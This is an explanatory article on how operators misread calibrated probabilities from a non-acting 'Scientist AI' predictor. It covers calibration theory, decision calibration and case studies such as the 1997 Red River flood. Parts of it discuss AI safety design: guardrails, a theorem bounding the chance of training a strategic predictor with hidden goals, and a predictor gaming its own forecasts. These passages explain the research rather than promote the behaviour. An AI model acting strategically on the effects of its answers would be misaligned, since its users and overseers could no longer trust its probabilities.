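# Operator error when acting on calibrated scientific AI predictions

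## Predictors that do not act, and the people who act on them

In AI safety, a predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and takes no action itself. Its operator is the person or team that asks the questions and acts on the answers. Before acting, the operator has to read the probability, work out which cases it applies to and weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. An operator error is a mistake in any of these steps, and it can happen even when the probability is as good as the evidence allows.

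Such errors matter more now that some researchers want to build very capable AI that only makes predictions and leaves the acting to people. A prominent design is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) traced the danger of advanced AI to the combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They argued that removing any one of these would also remove most of the risk of losing control. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to do without goals, and limits the system's actions to outputting probabilities. The first of several uses they proposed was helping human scientists work faster, in healthcare and other fields.

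### How the Scientist AI works

The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the opening example of LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The statement must be either true or false, so "Red is the best color" does not qualify, but "Yoshua prefers red to other colors" would.

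Two features of the training set this system apart from a chatbot. First, before training, a separate process rewrites the raw text so that it presents most of what people have written as things somebody said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true, and the predictor has to infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. Second, training does not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the problem with such a reward using a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to forecast how Brazil will do at the World Cup. He can make his forecast correct by predicting defeat and throwing the game. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that neither the training objective, nor the update rule, nor the choice among saved versions of the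 predictor favour one version because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The predictor can still forecast consequences when someone asks about them.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state in *The Scientist AI* that the system performs no experiments and has no drive to find anything out. If two theories fit past data equally well, it averages over both, and the ambiguity remains until a person acts to resolve it. The 2025 proposal envisages using the system's probabilities to design experiments, but in a laboratory that uses the predictor as a tool, people choose and run the experiments.

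Where a working system needs agency, Bengio and colleagues put it either in explicit code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold, or in human processes outside it. They require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, but not for the choices people make. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats the Scientist AI as one layer in a wider safety architecture, gives an example of the automated arrangement. A program proposes to deploy a software patch, and a deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with preset thresholds before it lets the patch through. When the user is a research team, a person makes the comparison, quite possibly without a preset threshold.

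LawZero has not finished building the Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training text but does not give a complete algorithm, and several of its assumptions are still untested. Evidence about operator error therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly from older decision aids in medicine and engineering.

### A worked example, and the meaning of "honest"

Consider a drug-development team with a new compound that it hopes to try in patients. The team asks a predictor for the probability that the compound causes liver injury. To make this a statement that is true or false, the team has to sharpen it: "At the planned dose, this compound causes serious liver injury in more than one patient in a thousand." Along with the statement it supplies the context, meaning the compound's structure, the dose and the laboratory results so far. The predictor returns 5%. (The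 team is fictitious, and so are its numbers.)

That 5% is a posterior, a probability that follows from a prior and a body of data by Bayes' rule. The prior is what one would assign before seeing the data. Suppose that, of compounds with this sort of chemistry, 20% harm the liver in the sense of the team's statement. That is the prior. The compound then comes through a set of cell tests, which harmful compounds pass 20% of the time and harmless ones 95% of the time. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "harmful and passed" by the probability of "passed":

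(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

The team can then predict something it has not yet observed, such as whether a rat study will show raised liver enzymes. Suppose harmful compounds raise them 80% of the time and harmless ones 10%. Weighting these rates by the posterior probabilities that the compound is harmful (5%) or harmless (95%) gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 13.5%.

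The Scientist AI is an attempt to do the same sum over every theory of the world that can be written down. In the notation of the 2026 paper, the prior is P₀, the dataset of n records is Dₙ, and the posterior is Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The prior favours short theories. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a theory's prior weight falls exponentially with its length in bits. If each bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. No computer can carry out the full sum, so the predictor, a neural network that the 2026 paper calls Q, only approximates the result.

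Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in a technical sense, meaning "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Calibrated means, roughly, that about 5% of the cases given a 5% probability come true. Non-strategic means that the prior, the class of models and the data determine the answer, and that no preference about its effects influences it. This definition concerns how the predictor arrives at a number, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the number can still be wrong. The posterior can be mistaken because the data are too few, the prior is bad, or the class of models leaves out the truth, and limited computing power can keep Q from matching the posterior.

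In the liver example, the same test results would have given 17% had the prior been 50%. A predictor that returned 17% would have been just as faithful to its prior and data as the one that returned 5%, and no more influenced by what the team hoped to hear. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their guarantee against overconfidence holds only for the general run of queries. Any predictor with finite training may be far too confident on rare questions. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions, which drug research deliberately seeks out.

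### What the safety case leaves out

The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" has a narrow meaning here. The designers name a harmful event, H. They also put a guardrail around the predictor, which is a check that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail, compared with releasing no answers at all, raises the log-odds of H by more than a fixed amount. The theorem then states that

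probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require coordinated errors, with the predictor repeatedly underestimating the danger in a consistent pattern. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. They offer this figure only as an indication of scale, since the theorem does not assume independence. They argue that C should also be small because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

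The paper's argument does not cover harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes", where the predictor lacked data or computing power. It also excludes misuse by people who intentionally deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways, and the safety of AI agents built on top of the predictor. The paper leaves hostile queries and deployments in which several predictors interact for later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, repeats the main exclusions and describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

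Suppose the drug team misreads its 5% in good faith, and patients are harmed. None of the exclusions covers this case. The "honest mistakes" in the paper are the predictor's, but the team could misread an answer that matched the posterior exactly. The team also did not intend harm or build an agent. The closest passage in LawZero's writings is a remark in the 2025 proposal that a user might turn the predictor into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently", by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. Doing this inadvertently would be an operator error, but a team can misread a single number without doing it.

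The paper's positive guarantees do not cover operator error either, and its safety case accounts for such error, if at all, only by assuming that it doesn't matter much. The argument for accuracy covers only the number that the predictor returns. In the safety theorem, the log-odds of H do reflect everything that follows from releasing an answer, including what people wrongly do with it. But the reason for thinking R small is that harm requires many coordinated departures from the honest posterior, and a good-faith blunder requires none, because an operator can misread a correct number. If operators blundered often enough to push H over the limit, the honest posterior would itself count as dangerous. The paper excludes that possibility with a separate condition, that guarded deployment of the honest posterior stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues state that someone must check or assume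 this condition for each harmful event and each deployment.

The theorem is about predictors with hidden goals, so this is hardly a fault in it. But even a perfect proof that the predictor behaves well would provide no information about the drug team's own behaviour.

### What counts as an operator error

An operator error is a faulty step between an honest prediction and an action, judged by what the operator could have known, not by the outcome. Suppose the team takes 5% to mean "safe" and drops the routine liver tests from its trial. Even if the compound turns out to be harmless, the team has made an operator error, because it knew, or could easily have known, that about one in twenty compounds with that rating is harmful.

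Another team gets the same prediction about a drug for a fatal illness. It understands the probability, keeps the liver tests, and judges the risk worth taking, but its compound turns out to be one of the harmful ones. Anyone who judged by results would blame this team for its bad luck and praise the careless team.

In other cases, the predictor itself is wrong. Companies may have left a family of failed compounds unpublished, so that the predictor returns 5% where fuller data would have led to 40%. If the team could not have known about the gap, the fault lies with those who produced the data or the predictor. If the predictor's documentation mentioned the gap and the team did not look, part of the fault moves to the team, even though the prediction and the injuries are the same. In many real cases, it will be debatable whether the team could have known.

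Deliberate misuse is the easiest to distinguish from operator error. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a series of steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but the predicted risk of harm from releasing that figure is 30%, so the system withholds it. This user may understand the probability perfectly well, but their purpose is harmful, whereas the drug team's is to help patients.

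Well-meaning operators make five main kinds of mistake. First, they misread the stated probability. For example, the team takes 5% to mean that five patients in a hundred will be injured, although the prediction was about the compound. Second, they ask about cases unlike those in the predictor's data, such as a compound from a chemical family that the data barely includes. Third, they treat a prediction as a recommendation, and proceed because 5% sounds low, without asking how bad an injury would be or how much good the drug would do. Fourth, they mistake an observed association for the effect of an action. If patients who also took a vitamin had fewer liver injuries, the team might start handing out the vitamin, although those patients may just have been healthier. Fifth, they chain predictions, using each answer to frame the next question, until they are running an experiment that nobody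 has examined as a whole.

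## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

Each of these mistakes starts from a number that the team has some reason to trust. Often the reason is that the predictor is calibrated. To define this, write Q for the probability that the predictor returns, and let Y be 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value q that it returns,

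P(Y = 1 | Q = q) = q.

Of the statements that received 5%, for example, 5% are true.

The left-hand side is a frequency over a set of cases, called the reference population. A predictor may be calibrated over the compounds a company screened in the last ten years but badly off over those it screens next year, so a claim of calibration means little without a stated population. Calibration also constrains only the average over all cases that share a value of q, not the outcome for any single compound or the average for a smaller group within those cases.

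### One rating, two kinds of compound

Suppose the predictor gives 1,000 compounds a 5% risk of being toxic to the liver, and 50 of them prove toxic. On this evidence it is perfectly calibrated at 5%. But 900 of the compounds belong to a familiar chemical class, and 18 of those (2%) are toxic. The other 100 belong to a new class, and 32 of those (32%) are toxic. A team that works only on the new class faces a risk more than six times the stated one. The overall rate also depends on the mix of classes. If half of the compounds rated 5% next year came from the new class, 17% of them would be toxic, even if the rate within each class stayed the same.

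Whether 5% was a bad prediction for the new class depends on what information the predictor had. If nobody recorded the chemical class, 5% may have been the best available figure. The 32% is also an average, and a chemist could probably split the new class into subgroups with different rates. Any case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency is the case's own probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that Bayesians face a similar problem when they choose a prior.

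Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, treated the problem as one of fairness. They observed that a lender could give every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated over the community, but the lender would still turn away members who were good risks. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. An existing predictor can be adjusted to meet this standard without losing accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

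In the liver example, a multicalibrated predictor would have to treat the two classes differently, provided that the class was among the groups it was calibrated for. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cover only groups that are large enough and that a reasonably simple computation can pick out from the recorded data. One of their bounds on the data needed grows with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. A class with 100 compounds in 1,000 might qualify, but one with three would not, and classes that small are common in drug research.

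*Beyond calibration* (2022) measured uneven errors of this kind in neural networks for images and text, and found that they were considerable even in networks that were calibrated overall. In ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, the error from grouping unlike cases together was larger than the calibration error.

In medicine, "calibrated" can mean something even weaker than the definition above. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, rank "mean calibration" lowest because it requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. A predictor that returned 4% for the familiar class and 14% for the new one would be wrong about both, but it would pass because its predictions average 5%, the overall rate. The highest level is strong calibration, where the predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics,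 and they write in their subtitle that this "occurs only in utopia".

### Accuracy and sharpness

A forecaster who predicted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated but useless. We need a second measure to distinguish such a forecaster from a good one. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, is a poor choice for uncommon events. If 50 of 1,000 compounds are toxic and the team reads anything below 50% as "not toxic", a predictor that returns 5% for every compound gives 950 correct calls, even though it doesn't distinguish between compounds at all.

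The Brier score does better. It is the average of (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 or 0 according to what happened, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the standard way to split it, which dates from 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Let b be the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and f its frequency among the cases that received a particular forecast p. Reliability is the average of (f − p)² over all cases. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good. Resolution is the average of (f − b)² and measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events. The table applies these measures to three predictors for the 1,000 compounds.

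| Forecast for familiar class / new class | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 2% / 32% | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0475 | 0.0394 |
| 1% / 60% | 0.0079 | 0.0081 | 0.0475 | 0.0473 |

The first two predictors are both calibrated, but only the second helps a team choose between compounds. It is sharper, meaning that its forecasts are further from the base rate. For a calibrated predictor, sharpness and resolution are equivalent. The predictor in the last row is sharper still, but its extra sharpness is overconfidence and does not improve its resolution.

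Siegert shows that reliability equals the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event among cases given that forecast. This turns the 1%/60% predictor into the 2%/32% one. It does not help the predictor that always returns 5%, because that predictor does not distinguish the classes. Recalibration is routine, but resolution is harder to add afterwards. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a standard recalibration method reduced a neural network's miscalibration on 13 of the 14 labels in a test dataset.

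The calibrated 5%/5% predictor and the miscalibrated 1%/60% predictor have nearly the same Brier score. The miscalibrated one is arguably safer for the team working on the new class. Its 60% is much too high, but the team would check a prediction of 60% and might not check one of 5%.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Since the Scientist AI is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, one might hope that calibration comes with the method. A theorem seems to support this. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, having seen how all earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is coherent, which here means that all the forecasts follow from a single probability distribution, Π, over everything that might be observed. A critic then picks a test set of days by any rule at all, as long as the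 decision to include a day uses only what was known the day before. Let pₖ be the proportion of rainy days in the test set up to day k, and πₖ the average forecast on those days. Dawid proved that, with Π-probability one, if the test set grows without limit, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0.

If the critic picks the days with a forecast close to 30%, it rains on close to 30% of them in the long run.

The proof uses the fact that each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome. Given what the forecaster knows, the expected gap between outcome and forecast is therefore zero every day. The gaps do not tend to accumulate in one direction, and their average approaches zero.

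All of this holds "with Π-probability one", where Π is the forecaster's own distribution, so the theorem is about what the forecaster must believe. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so by Dawid's theorem they must be certain of being calibrated, even though a week of ordinary weather would probably prove them wrong.

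More plausible priors can fail in the same way. The liver predictor reached its 5% by assuming that 20% of compounds with that chemistry are harmful. If the true share were 50%, about 17% of the compounds it rated at 5% would be harmful, but its calculations would still give 5%. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation of the statistics package Stan, describes a software check that can find faulty code but not a bad prior. The user draws parameters from the model's own prior, simulates data from them, and confirms that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

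Dawid's theorem assumes that the forecaster gets feedback, which might eventually correct the 20%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback, forecasters can expect to be calibrated on a set of events they consider interchangeable only if they also consider those events independent. Toxicity forecasts for related compounds are hardly independent, since one wrong assumption about the chemistry would skew them all. Feedback may also be slow, and the team may never get any on a compound it drops.

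Dawid saw his theorem as revealing a problem. Suppose a forecaster names the median of tomorrow's temperature each day, and over many days the temperature is above the median 80% of the time. A coherent forecaster must attribute this to chance, however long it continues. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and change or replace them when they clearly fail, even though this is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards. Kadane objected that no finite run of outcomes can settle a claim about an infinite one. That is true, but a drug team has only finite runs to use, and Dawid's advice seems right for its purposes.

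Dawid also gave conditions under which the forecasts do become calibrated in fact. Roughly, the forecaster's model must include the true distribution, the prior must not rule it out, and the data must be able to identify it. No amount of computation can guarantee the first condition, because it depends on the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding gap in their own argument, stating that their safety result holds relative to the posterior Pₙ rather than P*, the true distribution that generates the data. Their guarantee against overconfidence also compares the predictor only with the posterior, so it offers no protection if the posterior is itself overconfident.

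No forecasting method without randomisation can be guaranteed to be calibrated whatever the world is like. Oakes (1985) showed that for any fixed forecasting rule, there is a possible sequence of outcomes on which it is miscalibrated. For example, a rule for forecasting snow fails if it snows whenever the forecast probability is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) proves that every such rule fails on "typical" sequences of data, in a topological sense of the word. This should not worry a drug team much, because a compound's toxicity does not depend on the forecast, and a set of sequences can be typical in the topological sense while having probability zero.

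### Rare and severe outcomes

Checking calibration against real outcomes requires enough cases. A few hundred cases will give a fair idea of whether a stated risk of 5% is accurate, but the number needed for a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on what the test is supposed to show.

Gross underestimates of risk are the easiest errors to rule out. Suppose a predictor states a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 cases without an event are decent evidence that the true risk is not ten times the stated one. Showing in the same way that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an event. But a predictor whose stated risk was exactly right would fail this test about 95% of the time, because at least one event would occur.

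A fairer test would pass a correct predictor and catch one that states half the true risk. In 100,000 cases, testers should expect 10 events if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and 20 if it is 2 in 10,000. If they flag the predictor at 16 or more events, they will wrongly flag a correct one about 5% of the time and catch the understatement about 84% of the time.

Estimating the actual rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 events, and therefore a million cases. But *External validation of clinical prediction models*, a simulation study, found that 100 events are unlikely to be enough in many circumstances, even to determine whether predicted risks are right on average.

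Checking a predicted probability of about 1 in 10,000 against 100 observed events requires about a million cases that the predictor rated at that level. If the predictions are about compounds, no company has a million with that rating. For an explosion at a plant or the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, a large set of similar cases may not exist, and nobody would want 100 such events to happen.

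Pooling unrelated predictions, such as those about drugs, bridges and chemical plants, makes it easier to reach a million cases, but it brings back the two-class problem in a worse form. Suppose that 10,000 of the million cases come from one field where the true risk is 1 in 200, and produce 50 events. If the other 990,000 also produce 50, the pool has the predicted 100 events, even though the predictor has understated the risk in that one field by a factor of 50.

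Average scores don't help detect errors in small probabilities either. If a predictor returns 1 in 10,000 for events that happen 1 time in 1,000, the error adds (0.001 − 0.0001)², or less than a millionth, to a Brier score of about 0.001. A developer comparing versions of the predictor by their scores would never notice it. Guardrails often have to rely on small probabilities of serious harm, so the forecasts that matter most for safety are among the hardest to check. The support for them comes mostly from the reasoning behind them, and perhaps from a good record on similar but more common events.

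### Calibration for a particular decision

The guarantee considered so far doesn't depend on how anyone uses the prediction. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version based on the decisions that predictions inform. Its motivating example is a hospital that buys a predictor for skin diseases and has its own treatment options and costs. The predictor returns a list of probabilities for several possible diseases, and full calibration would have to hold for every list it might return. The data needed to certify this can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. But the hospital may have only two or three actions to choose from, and differences between lists matter only when they change which action it takes.

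Let X stand for the features of a case, p̂(X) for the prediction, and δ for the rule that the decision-maker uses to turn a prediction into an action. The loss ℓ(Y, a) is the cost of taking action a when the outcome is Y. The predictor is decision calibrated, for a given set of losses and rules, if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))],

where Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and Y is the real one. The left side is the average loss that the hospital can work out in advance, and the right side is the average loss it will actually suffer. Two guarantees follow. The hospital knows beforehand what its decisions will cost on average, and it cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for some other loss in the set.

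Zhao and colleagues showed that the amount of data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. Their algorithm looks for the division of predictions among actions that has the largest average error, corrects the predictions in each part, and repeats. They tested it on a public dataset of skin lesions in seven categories. Before the correction, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment generally had a much greater loss than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the actual and implied losses nearly matched, but the decisions themselves improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method still helped with 1,000 categories, though less. The experiments used an approximation to keep the computation manageable, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that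 decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general.

Suppose that going ahead with a toxic compound costs the drug company 100 units, and that a further test, which would catch every toxic compound, costs 10 units per compound. At a 5% risk, the expected cost of going ahead is only 5 units, so the company skips the test for all 1,000 compounds. It expects to lose 5,000 units and does, because 50 compounds are toxic, so both guarantees hold. The team with the new class, however, expects to lose 500 units on its 100 compounds but loses 3,200. Testing them all would have cost 1,000.

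Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee is an average over the population. They describe it as one that the provider of the predictor gives to the hospital, which cannot pass it on to each patient. They also consider only rules that depend on the prediction alone, so a rule that any chemist could suggest, such as "test every compound from the new class", falls outside their definition.

The guarantee also requires that the loss depend only on the outcome and the action, and that it be one of the losses for which the provider calibrated the predictor. In practice the guarantee is approximate, and the permitted error is a fixed fraction of the largest loss. If that fraction is one in a thousand and the worst outcome carries a loss of a million units, the average loss per decision may differ from the predicted loss by 1,000 units or more. A 1-in-10,000 risk of that outcome adds only 100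 units to the expected loss, so the predictor could miss the risk entirely and stay within the permitted error.

Finally, the decision-maker has to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the predicted probabilities. A team that treats 5% as "safe" without calculating expected loss is in effect following a rule suited to someone else's losses, and decision calibration does not guarantee that the rule will suit the team's own.

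## Misreading what a stated probability means

Even when the predictor's 5% is well calibrated for compounds like the team's, the team can misunderstand what the 5% is a probability of. They can do this in at least four ways: applying the number to the wrong set of cases, swapping a condition with the outcome it is meant to predict, mistaking a central estimate for a limit, or confusing uncertainty about how the world works with variation between cases.

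### The wrong reference class

Weather forecasts are the most familiar example of a misread probability. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what the phrase in the title means. The options were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose it, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. Respondents in those four cities most often chose 30% of the time, and most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the worst of the three.

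People had learned little from years of exposure to such forecasts. Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975, but most people in Amsterdam still misread them. Across the whole survey, the correlation between answering correctly and the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts was only 0.2. Some official explanations made matters worse, such as the Dutch meteorological institute's website, which explained a 30–70% chance of rain as rain "in some places".

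The exact percentages probably depend on the wording. A 1980 study of 79 people in Oregon offered longer, more careful options, and only 3% chose the "time" reading. Most of them instead misunderstood whether the forecast was for one spot or for anywhere in the area. The misreading had little effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who read the forecast correctly and 54% among those who chose "time".

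Misreading a probability can matter more in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Patients seemed less anxious when he began to describe the risk as the number of patients out of ten who had problems.

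The drug team that expects 5% of its patients to be injured is making the same mistake as the psychiatrist's patients, because the 5% was about the compound. A Bayesian predictor makes this mistake easier, since its probability applies to a single statement and doesn't come with a set of cases. Some meteorologists define rain forecasts in a similar way. By their definition, a forecaster who says 30% is indifferent between three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains. But people can only check forecasts over many cases, so there is always a class of cases to state. For the drug team, the full version would be: "Of the compounds that this predictor rates at 5%, about one in twenty causes serious liver injury in more than one patient in a thousand." This is clumsy, but it is hard to read as a claim about 5% of patients.

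Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend a similar sentence for rain forecasts and expect it to reduce misunderstanding. They did not test it, and the psychiatrist's experience is an anecdote, so the case for naming the reference class rests mostly on common sense.

### The inverted conditional

In the team's rat study, harmful compounds raise liver enzymes 80% of the time and harmless ones 10%. If the team asks the predictor only for the first figure and the enzymes then rise, the team may well conclude that the compound is 80% likely to be harmful.

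But 80% is the probability of raised enzymes given harm, written P(raised | harmful). The team needs P(harmful | raised), which Bayes' rule gives as

P(harmful | raised) = P(raised | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(raised) = 0.80 × 0.05 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

The two conditional probabilities are equal only when harm and raised enzymes are equally common. Here raised enzymes are nearly three times as common as harm, because the many harmless compounds produce so many false alarms.

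Doctors also confuse the chance of disease given a positive test with the chance of a positive test given disease. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described a woman with a 1% chance of breast cancer before a mammogram. Mammograms are positive in about 79% of women who have the disease and 9.6% of those who don't, so if hers is positive, her chance of cancer is about 8%. Eddy reported that roughly 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at about 75%, close to the 79% of women with cancer who test positive. His sample was informal, but later experiments confirmed that most people find such problems very hard.

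The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed stating the problem in "natural frequencies", which are counts from a single population. For the rat study, these would be:

- Of 1,000 compounds rated at 5%, 50 are harmful, and 40 of those raise the enzymes.
- Of the 950 harmless compounds, 95 raise the enzymes.
- So 135 compounds raise the enzymes, and 40 of them (30%) are harmful.

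The counts already reflect how rare harm is, so the reader doesn't have to remember to multiply by it. The reader still has to do so with counts from two separate samples, such as "80 of 100 harmful compounds and 10 of 100 harmless ones".

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students 15 Bayesian reasoning problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found lower success rates, 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Using natural frequencies has the best experimental support of the remedies for misreading considered here, but about three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis still got the answer wrong.

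A team with a predictor can more simply add the rat result to the context and ask directly whether the compound is harmful. The predictor will return about 30%. The team risks the inversion mainly when it does the last step of reasoning itself, for example because a laboratory result arrives after the team has questioned the predictor.

### A central estimate taken as a limit

In late February 1997 the US National Weather Service issued an outlook for the spring flood on the Red River at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, giving a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with average rain and snow. The river crested at 54.35 feet on 22 April, after overtopping the levees. The agency estimated the damage at $3.6 billion in and around East Grand Forks and neighbouring Grand Forks, North Dakota, and attributed no deaths directly to the flood.

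The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. In the twelve years between 1980 and 1997 that had an outlook, the river reached or passed the outlook's higher figure six times. But many users took the two numbers as a minimum and a maximum, according to *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of the flood. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes an analysis by the policy researcher Roger Pielke that drew on interviews with local decision makers. Some of them took 49 feet as exact, and others allowed for an error of anywhere from one to six feet. On 8 April the local newspaper wrote that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

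The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* gives the record of earlier outlooks, which was a better guide. From 1980 to 1996, the higher figure missed the actual crest at East Grand Forks by an average of 3.2 feet, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In 1989, one of the eleven years with outlooks, the river rose more than three feet above it. The US Army Corps of Engineers had recommended dikes of 52 feet, three feet above the outlook. This margin would have looked generous to someone who thought 49 feet was the maximum. Based on the record, there was perhaps a one-in-eleven chance that it would be too small, though eleven outlooks allow only a rough estimate.

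Two other things made the number seem more certain than it was. The National Weather Service repeated it for weeks, and according to the agency's timetable of the flood, was still citing 49 feet on 13 April, a week after a blizzard had added to the snow. The forecast also reassured people, even though it predicted the highest water on record, because 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and the city had survived that flood.

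The forecast itself was also at fault. The crest exceeded the outlook by more than any other since 1980, although one high crest doesn't refute a median. In its short-range forecast of 16 April, which should have been more precise, the agency predicted a crest of 50 to 50.5 feet, about 3.8 feet too low. Its estimate of the flow at the crest was nearly right, at 110,000 cubic feet per second against an actual 114,000. The error came from converting flow to height, which required forecasters to extend a curve beyond any flow previously measured there.

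The National Weather Service's *Hydraulic Analysis in the Grand Forks Vicinity* attributes 2.0 feet of the error to the river's very gentle slope, which makes the water stand higher when a flood is receding than when it is rising with the same flow. It attributes 0.8 feet to bridges and 0.4 feet to an earlier peak in the flow, and leaves 0.6 feet unexplained. The Corps of Engineers had a curve that would have given 54 feet for the predicted flow, but considered it a draft design tool and did not pass it on.

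A better reading of the outlook might not have saved the city. The textbook puts the error of past flood predictions at about 10%, and adding 10% to 49 feet gives 53.9 feet, still almost half a foot below the crest. But a better reading would have given people a reason to prepare for a flood that the levees could not hold.

After the flood, the agency's reviewers recommended giving the probability that the river would exceed particular levels, and by 2009 the agency was doing so. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet in Fargo, a city further upstream. A level given with a 50% chance is hard to mistake for a maximum, but the change of format does not show that people made better decisions. Some users the reviewers interviewed had wanted a single best estimate. Others had wanted a range but said they would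 use only its highest value, which would again mean treating the top of the range as a limit. Users can make the same mistake with a predictor that reports 90% intervals, which do not show how far outside them the other 10% of outcomes fall.

### Uncertainty about the world taken for variation between cases

Suppose the team plans to give its drug to 100 people, and the predictor assigns each of them a 5% probability of liver injury. This could describe two different situations. In one, some people are susceptible and others are not, so each person independently has a 1-in-20 risk. In the other, nobody knows whether the drug is toxic to humans, and there is a 5% chance that it injures everyone who takes it and a 95% chance that it injures no one.

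| | Independent 5% risk for each person | 5% chance that the drug injures everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of injuries | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no injuries | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of at least one injury | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance of 100 injuries | practically zero | 5% |
| Variance of the number of injuries | 4.75 | 475 |

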